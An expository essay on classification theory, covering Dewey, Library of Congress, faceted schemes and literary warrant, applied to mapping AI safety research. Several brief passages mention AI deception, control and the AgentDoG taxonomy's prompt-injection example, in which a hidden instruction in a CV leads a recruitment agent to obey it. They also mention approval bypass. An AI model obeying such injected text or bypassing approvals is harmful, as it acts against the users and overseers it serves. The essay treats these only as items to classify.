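# Classification theory and taxonomy design for mapping a new research field such as AI safety

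## What a classification is and what a map of a research field does

A classification scheme is a set of classes with rules for deciding which class a thing belongs to. Librarians use such schemes to shelve books, health ministries to count deaths by cause, and biologists to name plants and animals. A field map is any published scheme or diagram that divides a research field into parts. It may be a list of open problems, a tree of research agendas, the tags on a website or the headings under which a foundation invites proposals. AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, is a young field with several such maps, which divide it in different ways.

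Two fields of scholarship are relevant to designing classifications. Knowledge organisation, a branch of library science, studies how to build schemes that help people find documents. Sociologists and historians of classification study what happens after offices and professions come to rely on a scheme. The best-known book in the second field, *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), describes a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things in order to do some kind of work.

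### The parts of a scheme

A class is a group of things that meet a common condition, such as "books about bridges". Frické, in *Logical division*, an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), prefers to define a class by its condition rather than by a list of its members. This matters in a growing field, because "papers on bridges" remains the same class when new papers appear, while a class defined by a list would become a different class. Adding a condition to a class produces a subclass, as adding "warm-blooded" to "animals" produces "warm-blooded animals".

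A principle of division is the single characteristic used to split a class into subclasses. The reference entry *Principles of division* gives the example of historical literature, which a librarian can divide by place, person or period.

Sibling classes are mutually exclusive when nothing belongs to two of them, as with acute, right-angled and obtuse triangles. They are exhaustive when everything in the parent class belongs to at least one of them. Dividing triangles into only acute and obtuse is not exhaustive, because right-angled triangles belong to neither class.

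Dividing by one principle at each step is the usual way to make classes mutually exclusive. Frické uses the London Education Classification to show what goes wrong otherwise. It divided the people receiving education into teenager, adult, older person, parent and housewife. The first three classes are based on age, parent on a family relationship, and housewife on an occupation, so a housewife with children belongs in three classes at once.

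Bowker and Star name three ideal properties of a classification system (consistent principles, exclusive categories and complete coverage) and add that no working system they examined has them. Library staff, for example, move best sellers to a rental shelf and lock rare books away, so the shelves follow two or three principles at once, regardless of the catalogue. Hjørland, in *Classification*, also in the ISKO encyclopedia, argues that particular theories of classification require exclusivity and exhaustiveness, but classification as such does not. He also repeats the example of sorting rocks into those under ten grams, those from ten to under twenty, and so on. This scheme has all three properties but is useful for little beyond working out postage.

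So a scheme needs a purpose as well as tidy classes. Gnoli (2025) notes that biologists, farmers and economists group rice and bamboo differently, but he thinks an all-purpose classification may still be possible. ISKO's *Purposefulness of classification* also discusses whether one classification can serve every purpose, and its examples include a carpenter who needs a classification of wood.

Even in a well-divided scheme, each class needs warrant, which is evidence that justifies having it, such as existing publications, users' requests or expert opinion. The idea goes back to the English librarian E. Wyndham Hulme, who argued in 1911 that the periodic table is no reason for a library to have a class for gold if nobody has written books about gold. Barité's *Literary warrant* traces the later history of the idea. The editors of the Dewey Decimal Classification, a scheme for shelving library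 books, consider adding a subdivision when they find twenty or more works on a topic that has no place of its own. F. W. Lancaster argued in 1977 that users' requests matter more than the books already in a system, a principle that became known as user warrant. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, because newcomers may ask for a topic on which hardly anyone has published.

### Typologies, ontologies and diagrams

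People use "taxonomy", "typology" and "classification" loosely, often to mean the same thing. Hjørland reports that, for the methodologist Alberto Marradi, a taxonomy applies several principles of division one after another, while a typology applies them all at once. For example, crossing "intelligent or not" with "motivated or not" gives a typology of four kinds of student.

In information science, an ontology is a formal statement of what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate, usually in a form a computer can process. A classification scheme would put a paper in the class "evaluation", whereas an ontology could record that the paper *introduces* a benchmark, that the benchmark *measures* a behaviour, and that some model *exhibits* that behaviour.

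A diagram of a field may have no rules for assigning papers to categories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international list of research topics, groups technical work into risk assessment, the development of systems, and control after deployment, and draws the three as overlapping circles. The overlaps are accurate, since some assessment tools also serve the other two areas. But the diagram is only a map of the field, not a classification scheme, because it has no rule for where a cataloguer should put a paper that falls in an overlap.

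### Why AI safety is hard to divide

AI safety research ranges from philosophical argument about whether very capable machines would share human interests, through experiments on existing models, to proposals for law. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that machines smarter than people could end humanity, and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that recast such concerns as five technical problems. The field is young, and most of its literature is recent. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020, 0.5% of that year's papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Over those years the work also shifted from understanding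 models towards attacking and constraining language models, so the proportions of the classes in a map drawn in 2020 would have been wrong by 2025.

The disciplines also use different methods. Mathematicians write proofs, computer scientists measure performance on tests, sociologists conduct interviews, and lawyers draft rules. The obvious list of classes for such a field ("interpretability", "biological risk", "governance") repeats the mistake of the education scheme by mixing different kinds of class. Interpretability is a method, biological risk is a danger, and governance is a kind of remedy.

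*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on what belongs in the field and describes three existing views. The broadest, the Safety Conception, includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to large-scale disasters from future systems, and treats bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft or power plants and estimates their likelihood. It excludes philosophical work and most policy proposals because they do not use engineering methods.

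Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge these by two tests: whether the concept explains what unites the field's typical research programmes, and whether using it would help to reduce harm. They argue that the Safety Conception wins on both. To the objection that it lets in everything, they reply that it still excludes a good deal of work that isn't about reducing harm, such as work on whether the power of those who run AI systems is legitimate, or on how AI might improve political representation. The exclusions are real, but the conception still leaves a map-maker with a very large field to cover. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow conception for a practical reason. They wanted to measure the definition that AI companies use in their own safety policies, because it determines which risks oblige a company to act.

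The border between AI safety and computer security is also disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, much of the work on deliberate misuse would fall outside AI safety.

These disagreements are partly between groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the study of bias, accountability and present harms) from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each paper by its keywords, and traced who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one camp, and only 9.5% of papers mixed the two vocabularies. The split is not as clean as this makes it look, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both sides by the same keyword measure. Still, a map that puts safety and ethics in separate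 branches will follow an existing division between research groups.

Even the size of the field depends on the definition. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, gives more than 2,000 safety papers for 2025, about 12% of a pool of roughly 18,000. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 in a pool of 20,160. The gap is wider for earlier years. *Brainrot* gives about 600 papers for 2022, while Silva and Oduro found 160 for 2023. The two studies cover slightly different conferences, but that cannot explain a difference this large.

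Warrant does not easily settle which topics should have their own class. Among Silva and Oduro's safety papers, scheming and deception was the main topic of 14, dangerous-capability evaluations of 11, control (keeping an untrustworthy model from doing damage) of 2, and biological risk of 1. None would reach Dewey's threshold of twenty, although these topics feature most in public arguments for the field. The corpus leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, so the low counts may reflect where people publish more than how much they publish. Anyone who uses publications as warrant has to decide first which publications count.

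### What people use a field map for

Researchers use field maps to find papers, and newcomers use them to learn what the main problems are and whom to read. Funders use them to divide money. Governments and scholars of science use them to count research output and follow its growth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline also influence who collaborates with whom and which experts politicians invite to speak.

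One scheme rarely serves all of these purposes well, as Silva and Oduro's study shows. They gave each paper exactly one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. This works well for counting because no paper counts twice, the shares add up to 100%, and 2020 can be compared with 2025. But they needed rules for borderline cases. For example, they classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

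Suppose an engineer wants to know the side effects of alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what its developers want. She looks in the safety class, where alignment training is one of the largest topics. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that such training, or filters against toxic language, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but all of these papers are in the ethics class. The engineer misses the evidence she most needs, even though nobody has made an error. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that race research is classified as ethics partly because of their own rule, and they checked their conclusions with measures that do not depend on the class, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm.

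The World Health Organization's list of diseases has a similar limit. The word *statistical* in its full title means, as Bowker and Star explain, that the list covers only diseases frequent enough to matter in the statistics, so a doctor may not find a very rare disease in it.

Filing a paper in two classes would help the engineer, but the class totals would no longer sum to the number of papers. Silva and Oduro did allow several labels for methods, a small step towards describing works by facets, or separate dimensions.

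### Eight works to classify

Definitions are easy to accept until you have to classify a work that doesn't fit them neatly. The following eight works are invented, but a map of AI safety has to deal with works of each kind.

- The probe: researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, so that it flags deceptive answers.
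- The debate method: two copies of a model argue for and against an answer, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges which copy won. The verdict then serves to train the model.
- The misuse benchmark: a set of harmful tasks, with a score for how often AI agents (models that act through software tools) carry them out when a user asks.
- The shutdown proof: a theorem stating conditions under which an agent pursuing a goal accepts being switched off. It involves no experiment and no existing system.
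- The data filter: a program that removes hazardous biology from the text on which a model will train, so that the model never learns it.
- The replication: a second team repeats a published interpretability experiment, one that claimed to explain how a model computes something, and reports how much of the result holds.
- The evaluation library: shared code with which other researchers run their tests. It contains no finding of its own.
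- The harm study: interviews and records showing which groups of people a deployed chatbot has hurt.

Whether some of them belong to the field is in doubt even before anyone defines the classes. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude the harm study, the Engineering Conception would exclude the shutdown proof, and a definition limited to unintended harm would place the misuse benchmark in computer security. The evaluation library is hard to place under any of these definitions, because it prevents no harm itself but much other work relies on it.

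Anyone mapping AI safety has to place these works somewhere or leave them out. How should people structure maps of a field like this, and what happens to the field when institutions adopt one?

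## Hierarchies that list every class in advance

An enumerative hierarchy is a tree of classes that its makers list in advance, and anyone classifying a work picks a class from the list. Most public libraries use one to number their shelves. Satija explains in *Species of bibliographic classifications* that librarians needed a name for these older schemes only after 1933, when the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published a different kind of scheme, the Colon Classification.

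### From the top split to the leaves

Melvil Dewey, an American librarian, published the Dewey Decimal Classification in 1876. It splits all knowledge into ten main classes, mostly by discipline, such as 500 for science and 700 for arts and recreation. Each class has up to ten divisions, and each division has up to ten sections. Digits after the decimal point divide the sections further. *The Dewey Decimal Classification* (Mitchell and Vizine-Goetz, 2009) gives the example of cross-country skiing: 700 is arts and recreation, 790 is recreational and performing arts, 796 is athletic and outdoor sports, 796.9 is ice and snow sports, 796.93 is skiing and snowboarding, and 796.932 is cross-country skiing. Artificial intelligence is at 006.3, under "special computer methods".

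At each level the editors choose a principle of division, split the class, and check that each part has enough works to warrant its own number. A topic with too few works gets "standing room", a mention in a note under a broader number, and may get its own number later. OCLC, the scheme's publisher, also states a rule of inheritance in its *Introduction to the Dewey Decimal Classification*, which is that whatever is true of a class must be true of everything below it.

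The Library of Congress designed its own classification in the 1890s, after Melvil Dewey rejected the changes it wanted to make to his. It has 21 main classes marked by letters. D is history, DC the history of France, and DC203 Napoleon. The numbers don't show which topic belongs under which, so the Library of Congress indents subtopics on the page, as in an outline. *Numbers You Can Count On* (Bryant, 1993) reports that the staff took nearly a hundred years to complete the basic system and were adding or changing about 5,000 class numbers a year.

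The Library of Congress scheme is much closer to a pure list than Dewey is. Dewey's editors had listed nearly 27,000 numbers in the main schedules by 2009, but cataloguers can also build numbers by following instructions. For example, they add 05, for periodicals, to 514, for topology, to get 514.05 for a journal of topology.

### Classes that overlap and subjects that scatter

Lists this long tend to have two faults. One is that they put classes made by different principles of division side by side. Dewey's sociology section has "social interaction" and "groups of people" as siblings. A study of friendship among women belongs in both, because friendship is a kind of interaction and women are a group. OCLC's table of preference ranks interaction above groups, so the study goes to 302.34 rather than 305.4, the number for women. The table makes cataloguers consistent, but a reader who looks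 only at 305.4 will miss the study. Hjørland's *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)* reports that Benjamin Custer, who edited the 17th edition (1965), admitted that earlier editions had not always kept the principles apart.

The other fault is scatter, where books on one subject end up in several places. Dewey puts books on garlic in botany, garden crops, pharmacology, food and cooking. Clothing is in psychology, customs and fashion design, among other places. This happens because a tree has to put one characteristic first. Dewey's editors put discipline first, so a thing that several disciplines study ends up in several branches. If they put the thing first, all the books on garlic would stand together, but the botany books would be spread over hundreds of plants. Consistent division can remove overlapping classes, but it can't remove scatter, so the makers can only choose what to scatter.

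Dewey's guiding principle is to class a work in the discipline for which the author intended it, so a zoologist's general book on agricultural pests goes with agriculture, where farmers will look. An alphabetical index lists every number where a subject such as garlic appears, so readers can find the books on it, but those books are still shelved in different places.

The same thing happens to books about AI safety. Library of Congress cataloguers put Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book on machine learning and human values, under science in their own scheme (Q334.7) and under ethics in Dewey (174.90063). Someone browsing the artificial intelligence shelf (006.3) in a Dewey library will not find it.

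### Ranganathan's argument against lists

Ranganathan thought that lists had a deeper problem than overlap or scatter. Hjørland (2007), in *Enumerative systems*, quotes the argument from Ranganathan's *Philosophy of Library Classification* (1951). In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Knowledge keeps growing, and a new subject can branch off from any point in it.
2. Nobody can know these subjects before they appear.
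3. An enumerative scheme contains only the subjects that its makers knew or anticipated.
4. So works will appear on subjects for which the scheme has no class, and the scheme will fail.

The first premise is hard to dispute. ISKO's *Colon Classification* reports that Ranganathan was struck by the specialised and interdisciplinary subjects that emerged after the First World War, and judged that Dewey's scheme suited the simpler literature of the nineteenth century. *Modes of Growth of Subjects*, by Satija, Madalli and Dutta, describes the ways he thought subjects form, including fission, in which a subject splits, and fusion, in which subjects merge. A tree can handle fission easily by placing the new subjects under the old one, but fusion is harder because a merged subject such as biochemistry has two parents and a tree allows only one.

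The second premise is less secure. Hjørland notes that Ranganathan expected his method to cope with new subjects because new subjects combine existing categories. If so, some of them are foreseeable. For example, anyone who knows of a new kind of AI model can predict that people will write about its misuse. If a new subject contains a truly new idea, no scheme has a term ready for it. Husain (1989), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Accomodation of New Subjects in Colon Classification*, concedes that new subjects have always been a problem for every classification scheme. Lists may still handle new subjects worse than other schemes do, but the difference is one of degree.

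One reply to the third premise is that editors can revise a list. The first edition of Dewey had 926 classes, and editors have since multiplied that number almost thirtyfold. Green, in *Melvil Dewey's Ingenious Notational System*, counts room for expansion among the strengths of decimal numbers, since editors can always add another digit. The Library of Congress scheme also has room for new top-level classes, because five letters of the alphabet are still free, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that sets standards for describing documents.

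Satija cites the International Classification, published by the American librarian Fremont Rider in 1961, as a list that failed. It had 17,576 fixed classes, one for every combination of three letters, and no library uses it. Satija concludes that a broad enumerative scheme cannot survive while knowledge grows so quickly. But the Library of Congress scheme is broad and enumerative, and it is one of the most widely used in the world. Rider's example shows at most that a list fails when nobody can add to it, and his scheme also had to compete with ones that libraries had already adopted.

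Editors can add a digit to make room below an existing class, but this doesn't help with a subject that falls between two branches. They also overlook some subjects. Hjørland found no class for knowledge organisation itself in the 23rd edition of Dewey, although there are many books on it.

Another reply is that most possible subjects are never written about. Describing AI safety research by ten methods, ten dangers and ten kinds of system gives 1,000 possible subjects, but Silva and Oduro found only 1,282 safety papers at the main conferences in 2025. Unless those papers were spread very evenly, most of the 1,000 subjects would have none. An editor of Dewey wrote in 1951 that "a number without a book is wasted effort". This is a good answer to the objection that a list must be impossibly long, but Ranganathan could still object that nobody knows in advance which subjects people will write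 about.

Together, the replies weaken his conclusion. Editors can wait for a literature to appear and then add a class. Until they do, a new work goes in the nearest broader class, which is imprecise but is a failure only if every subject must have its own place from the start. The imprecision matters more when the field grows quickly and editors rarely revise the list. Ranganathan himself accepted that a list can be suitable and even economical for a closed body of knowledge, and Satija calls it the best choice for a small, static collection. AI safety is neither closed nor static, but one year's papers are a fixed set, so a list could suit them.

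### What a list does well

A printed book can stand in only one place, so a library must give each book exactly one number. OCLC supplies rules for choosing it. If a book explains how one thing influenced another, it goes with the thing influenced, so a study of Shakespeare's influence on Keats goes with Keats. Otherwise, a book on two subjects goes with the one it treats more fully. If it treats them equally, it goes with the one whose number comes first.

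When each work gets one class, the totals add up, as Silva and Oduro's did, and in a tree they add up at every level. Every work in 796.93 (skiing and snowboarding) is also in 796.9 (ice and snow sports), so the count at any level is the sum of the counts below it plus the works classed at that level itself. A small library can use the same scheme as a large one by dropping digits, putting a book on French cooking at 641.5 (cooking) instead of 641.5944. The totals still depend on the rules for doubtful cases. For example, a history that gives equal space to the United States and Japan counts as Japanese history because 952 (Japan) comes before 973 (United States).

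Trees are also easy to browse. OCLC's *Use DDC main classes* advises cataloguers to work down from the main class, because this keeps the subject's wider context in view. Newcomers can do the same without knowing the field's vocabulary, which they would need to use a search box. Karen Markey concluded in 2006, in a review cited by Hjørland, that library users who searched by classification online still mostly browsed a plain list in shelf order.

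A tree also makes it clear who is responsible for what. If a foundation assigns each branch to one staff member, every proposal has one reader, and no two people each expect the other to handle it. But a proposal that spans two branches gets a reader who knows only half of its subject.

Mills (2004) disagrees, arguing in *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval* that logical division, applied properly, leads to facets, and that a faceted scheme is the only viable kind. Yet libraries in more than 138 countries use Dewey, and even in India it is now more common than Ranganathan's faceted Colon Classification. Hjørland attributes much of Dewey's success to administration, since the Library of Congress supplies ready-made numbers that save each library the work of classifying. Dewey's popularity is therefore good evidence that a shared list saves labour, but weak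 evidence that it helps readers find what they want.

### Eight works in a taxonomy from 2025

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* is an enumerative hierarchy of AI safety. A postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) posted it online and asked readers for corrections. Its eight headings are alignment, security, robustness and reliability, interpretability and transparency, formal methods and structured reasoning, evaluation and deployment, model governance, and socio-technical factors. These are divided into 31 classes, each with a one-line description and many with example topics. The author warns that some categories overlap and that the level of detail reflects how well the author knows a topic, not how important it is. The eight invented works from the previous section fit as follows.

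| Work | Classes that could hold it | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Behavioral analysis and probing; eliciting latent knowledge; optimization pressure and failure modes; runtime monitoring | Several |
| Debate method | Scalable oversight | One |
| Misuse benchmark | Benchmarking | One |
| Shutdown proof | Optimization pressure and failure modes; agent foundations | Several |
| Data filter | Data management | One, loosely |
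| Replication | Mechanistic interpretability | One |
| Evaluation library | No class for shared tools | None |
| Harm study | Fairness; societal impact | Several |

The debate method is the easiest to place, because the author names debate as an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising answers that people can't check directly. The misuse benchmark could arguably go under red-teaming, which the author says includes detecting dangerous capabilities, but a class for benchmarks is the more obvious choice. The data filter fits less well under data management, whose description mentions quality, legality and diversity, but not danger.

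The probe could go in any of four classes under three headings. The author says that the categories are research areas, not threats or stages in a model's life, but not all the headings fit that description. Alignment, security and robustness are properties that people want a system to have. Interpretability is a way of studying a system, while evaluation and deployment are stages. The probe belongs under interpretability because of its method, under alignment because it looks for deception, and under deployment if a company runs it while the model answers users. The shutdown proof has the same problem. Its topic, whether an agent accepts correction, is listed under alignment, while its method, theory about ideal agents, is listed under formal methods.

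The author also misplaces a class by putting model editing and machine unlearning, which change what a model knows, under interpretability and transparency. They may draw on interpretability research, but they aren't a kind of it, so this placement breaks Dewey's rule that whatever is true of the whole is true of its parts.

Overlap does little harm in a list meant to show newcomers what exists, but it is a problem for anyone using the list to count papers or divide money, because the list has no rule for choosing between two classes. Dewey's rule of taking whichever class comes first would give the probe, the shutdown proof and the harm study one place each. The proof would go under alignment, and a count of work on agent foundations would miss it. If formal methods came before alignment in the list, the same rule would put the proof under formal methods instead.

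No such rule can place the evaluation library, because there are no candidate classes to choose between. Every class under evaluation and deployment is a kind of test, argument or safeguard, and the library is the code that other people's tests run on. Cataloguers using Dewey could put it under the evaluation and deployment heading itself, as they do with works too general for any one subclass. The library would then have a number, but it would be grouped with general works on evaluation, and nothing would mark it as a tool.

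## Describing each work by several independent facets

The probe could fit four classes in the 2025 taxonomy, but a tree allows only one. A faceted scheme avoids this choice by describing each work along several dimensions, or facets, each with its own short list of terms to choose from.

Online shops use facets to describe their products. Hjørland's *Facet analysis* gives the example of a website where customers could choose a camera by resolution, style, brand and price. The shop doesn't need a ready-made class for every kind of camera, because each customer combines the terms.

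In facet analysis, the method behind such schemes, the classifier divides a work's subject into aspects, chooses a term for each from the matching facet, and combines the terms in a fixed sequence called the citation order. The British information scientist B. C. Vickery wrote in 1960 that each facet should come from a single characteristic and that facets should not overlap. Facet analysis therefore keeps the old rule of using one principle of division at a time, but applies the principles in parallel instead of nesting them.

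### Ranganathan's five categories

Ranganathan took the idea from Meccano, a toy construction set of strips, nuts and bolts. Satija reports that in 1924 Ranganathan watched a salesman at Selfridge's, a London department store, build different models from one kit. He then designed a scheme that lists simple concepts instead of finished subjects and joins them with punctuation marks, as the bolts join the strips. At first the colon was the only mark, which is why the scheme is called Colon Classification.

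Each main class originally had facets of its own, such as "problem" or "substance". In the fourth edition (1952) Ranganathan reduced them all to five categories:

- Personality is the thing that the subject is mainly about.
- Matter is a material or a property.
- Energy is an action or process.
- Space is a place.
- Time is a period.

To classify a book about the treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s, the classifier works out the subject from the title, preface or contents, and picks the main class, medicine. She then looks for the categories, from time, the easiest to recognise, to personality, the hardest. She finds the 1950s (time), India (space), treatment (energy), tuberculosis (matter) and the lungs (personality). She writes them after the main class in the opposite order, with a different mark before each, which gives "medicine, lungs; tuberculosis: treatment.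 India ' 1950s". A real class number uses codes instead of words.

This citation order runs from the most concrete category to the most abstract. When one category occurs several times in a subject, Ranganathan's wall-picture principle determines the order of those occurrences. A mural cannot exist without a wall, so the wall comes first. By a related rule, a study of laser surgery would be classed by patient, operation, surgeon and laser, in that order.

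The categories are harder to apply than they look in this example. Guitars count as matter in music, and so do books in library science. What the fourth to sixth editions treated as energy became matter in the seventh. Satija admits that personality occurs in every main class but is hard to define in general. Ranganathan suspected that most people mentally arrange facets in much the same order, whatever their mother tongue, and that his own order was close to it, but Satija finds no empirical evidence for this.

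Many librarians accepted the technique, but few accepted that there are exactly five categories. Vickery used thirteen for science and technology. So someone mapping a new field can use the technique with different facets.

### Four facets for AI safety

The following scheme is an illustration with four facets and 20 terms.

| Facet | Terms |
|---|---|
| Problem (6) | Deception; loss of control; misuse; opacity; social harm; uncheckable answers |
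| Method (5) | Examining internals; interviews and records; proof; testing; training |
| Object (5) | Deployed product; idealised agent; language model; tool-using agent; training data |
| Contribution (4) | Finding; replication; resource; technique |

"Opacity" means nobody understands how a system reaches its answers. "Training" covers any change to how a model learns or what it learns from. "Resource" covers things other researchers reuse, such as code or sets of test tasks.

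The 20 terms give 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 600 combinations, and an enumerative hierarchy would have to list 600 classes to be equally specific. If researchers start work on a seventh problem, the editor adds one term, which creates 100 new combinations. The classifier can also leave a facet blank where it does not apply, as the Colon Classification allows. Allowing blanks in any facet, but not in all four at once, gives 7 × 6 × 6 × 5 − 1 = 1,259 possible descriptions.

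The eight invented works have these descriptions:

| Work | Problem | Method | Object | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Deception | Examining internals | Language model | Technique |
| Debate method | Uncheckable answers | Training | Language model | Technique |
| Misuse benchmark | Misuse | Testing | Tool-using agent | Resource |
| Shutdown proof | Loss of control | Proof | Idealised agent | Finding |
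| Data filter | Misuse | Training | Training data | Technique |
| Replication | Opacity | Examining internals | Language model | Replication |
| Evaluation library | (blank) | Testing | (blank) | Resource |
| Harm study | Social harm | Interviews and records | Deployed product | Finding |

The probe now has one description instead of four competing classes, because it can be listed under both deception and interpretability. The shutdown proof's topic and method can both be recorded. The evaluation library, which had no class in the 2025 taxonomy, is now described as a resource for testing. Its problem and system facets are blank because it serves work on any problem and any kind of system.

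Some works are hard to classify even within a single facet. A deployed chatbot is also a language model, so the object facet needs a rule, such as using "deployed product" only when the evidence comes from people who used the system. The misuse benchmark contains both tasks (a resource) and agents' scores (a finding). It is classified here as a resource because other researchers will reuse the tasks, though another classifier could reasonably choose differently.

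### Changing the citation order

On a shelf or in a printed list, works that share a term in the first facet are grouped together. The next table shows which of the eight works are grouped together when each facet goes first. Works it does not mention stand alone.

| First facet | Works that come together |
|---|---|
| Problem | Misuse benchmark and data filter |
| Method | Probe and replication; misuse benchmark and evaluation library; data filter and debate method |
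| Object | Probe, debate method and replication |
| Contribution | Probe, debate method and data filter; misuse benchmark and evaluation library; shutdown proof and harm study |

A foundation that wants to reduce misuse would sort works by problem first, so that a misuse benchmark and a misuse filter appear together. A student learning interpretability would sort by method first, so that a probe appears beside a replication. Sorting by contribution first would group a theorem with a set of interviews, which would help hardly anyone.

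Facets therefore don't eliminate scatter. If the citation order is problem, method, object, contribution, the misuse papers stay together, but interpretability papers may be filed in six places, one for each problem. Replications are the most scattered, since they may be filed in 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 places. Four facets allow 24 citation orders, and each favours some readers over others.

Mills thought it rash to call one order of facets the best, and asked only for an order that no other clearly beats. Hjørland objects that the facet tradition has no method for finding out which order helps a given group of readers. He also quotes Vickery's account of the first Cranfield experiments, an early British comparison of indexing systems. The faceted scheme did worse than the other systems until the testers entered each topic in several places, which raised its success rate to 83%. This suggests that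 the single fixed order caused at least part of the scheme's poor performance.

Software removes much of the difficulty of ordering facets, because a reader can find all replications whichever facet comes first. But a printed report still has to choose which facet to use for its main headings, and a foundation with one officer for each programme has to decide whether to divide its programmes by problem or by method.

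### Faceted schemes in physics and AI risk

For decades, physics journals used the Physics and Astronomy Classification Scheme (PACS), a hierarchy of numbered codes. In 2016 the American Physical Society replaced it in its own journals with Physics Subject Headings (PhySH), whose facets include research areas, physical systems and techniques. A paper that uses neutron scattering to study superconductivity in cuprates, a family of copper compounds, can have separate terms for the technique, the research area and the material, so nobody has to choose one of them as its main subject.

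AI risk has a similar scheme. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that collects risks from other people's lists and reclassifies them all. The March 2026 version of the paper gives a total of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The latest database update, on 4 December 2025, added nine documents (McCarron, *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*).

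Slattery and colleagues found that some authors classified risks by how they arise and others by the resulting harm. Specific harms didn't fit the causal categories, and the causal categories were too broad to be useful alone, so the team built two taxonomies and applied both to each risk.

The causal taxonomy has three facets:

- Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- Intent is whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal.
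- Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each facet also has an "other" option, which makes nine terms and 27 combinations. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and discrimination, divided into 24 subdomains. There were 23 subdomains in December 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024).

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies facets to the failures of AI agents. Earlier lists treated prompt injection and unauthorized access as two kinds of risk on the same level. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, is a source of the problem, while unauthorized access happens afterwards. One incident can involve both, and with a flat list whoever is classifying it has to choose one, as with the housewife who has children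 in the London education scheme.

*AgentDoG* has separate facets for the source of the risk (8 terms), how the agent fails (14) and the real-world harm (10). These 32 terms give 1,120 combinations. If an applicant hides an instruction in a CV and a recruitment agent obeys it, the source is an injection through a document, whatever the agent then does and whoever is harmed.

The separation is sound but hard to keep to, even in the paper that proposed it. The introduction treats unauthorized access as a harm, while the section on the taxonomy treats it as a form of agent behaviour. A sample output in the paper gives a harm as the risk source and a failure mode as the harm. This is probably a mistake, but it is the kind that the scheme should prevent.

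New kinds of agent soon made the terms too coarse. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three facets and changes only the terms. For OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its state between sessions, it adds terms such as approval bypass. For Codex, a coding agent, it narrows the existing term for failing to check a tool's output, so that it covers test results and build logs. Results for the different agents can still be compared on the three facets. A flat list can also gain new terms, but it has no upper level that stays fixed.

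### Dependent facets and empty combinations

Facets are independent when knowing an item's term in one doesn't help predict its term in another. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause, 38% come from humans, 35% are intentional and 62% arise after deployment. If these three facets were independent, about 8% of the risks (0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62) would have all three properties, but 18% do. The second-largest combination, unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment, makes up 14% of the risks, compared with about 9% if the facets were independent. Seven of the 27 combinations make up less than 2% each.

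Some of this dependence comes from the literature. Authors mostly describe people who do harm deliberately and machines that do it by accident, and separate facets make this pattern visible. Some of it also follows from the definitions. Deliberate disinformation belongs under malicious actors, so the subdomain for false or misleading information covers only accidental cases, and choosing it also determines the intent.

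*AgentDoG* calls its three dimensions orthogonal, meaning independent, and they are nearly so in its data. But the researchers generated the data artificially, drawing the source, failure and harm separately for each example. They then discarded about 48% of the examples for faults, such as events that didn't match their assigned labels. The data therefore show that many combinations can be imagined, but not how often they occur or whether the facets vary independently in real incidents. The descriptions also overlap, since "unauthorized information disclosure" is a failure mode and the definition of privacy harm includes unauthorized disclosure of information.

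Empty combinations are common, either because there are fewer examples than combinations or because some values are unlikely to occur together. The test set for *AgentDoG* has 250 unsafe examples, so at least 870 of its 1,120 combinations have none. In the illustrative scheme for AI safety, only proofs are likely to study idealised agents, so 96 of the 600 combinations will probably be empty.

Empty combinations matter less here than in an enumerative hierarchy, because nobody has to write them out or number them. But readers may pick three sensible terms and find nothing, without knowing whether the field has a gap or the combination makes no sense. For the same reason, someone mapping the field can't take an empty cell as evidence that a topic is neglected. The scheme can express 600 combinations, but that number doesn't measure how much research exists.

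### How well coders agree

Coders using a faceted scheme make several decisions about each work, and they can disagree on any of them. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of four facets, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on the whole description only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66% of the time.

Few figures on agreement have been published. For the MIT database, one person coded each risk and discussed doubtful cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues report one measure of agreement, 21 out of 23, but it covers whether an article was relevant to the review, not how to classify a risk. They say they have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. So the percentages above describe how one team reads the literature, and another team might get different ones.

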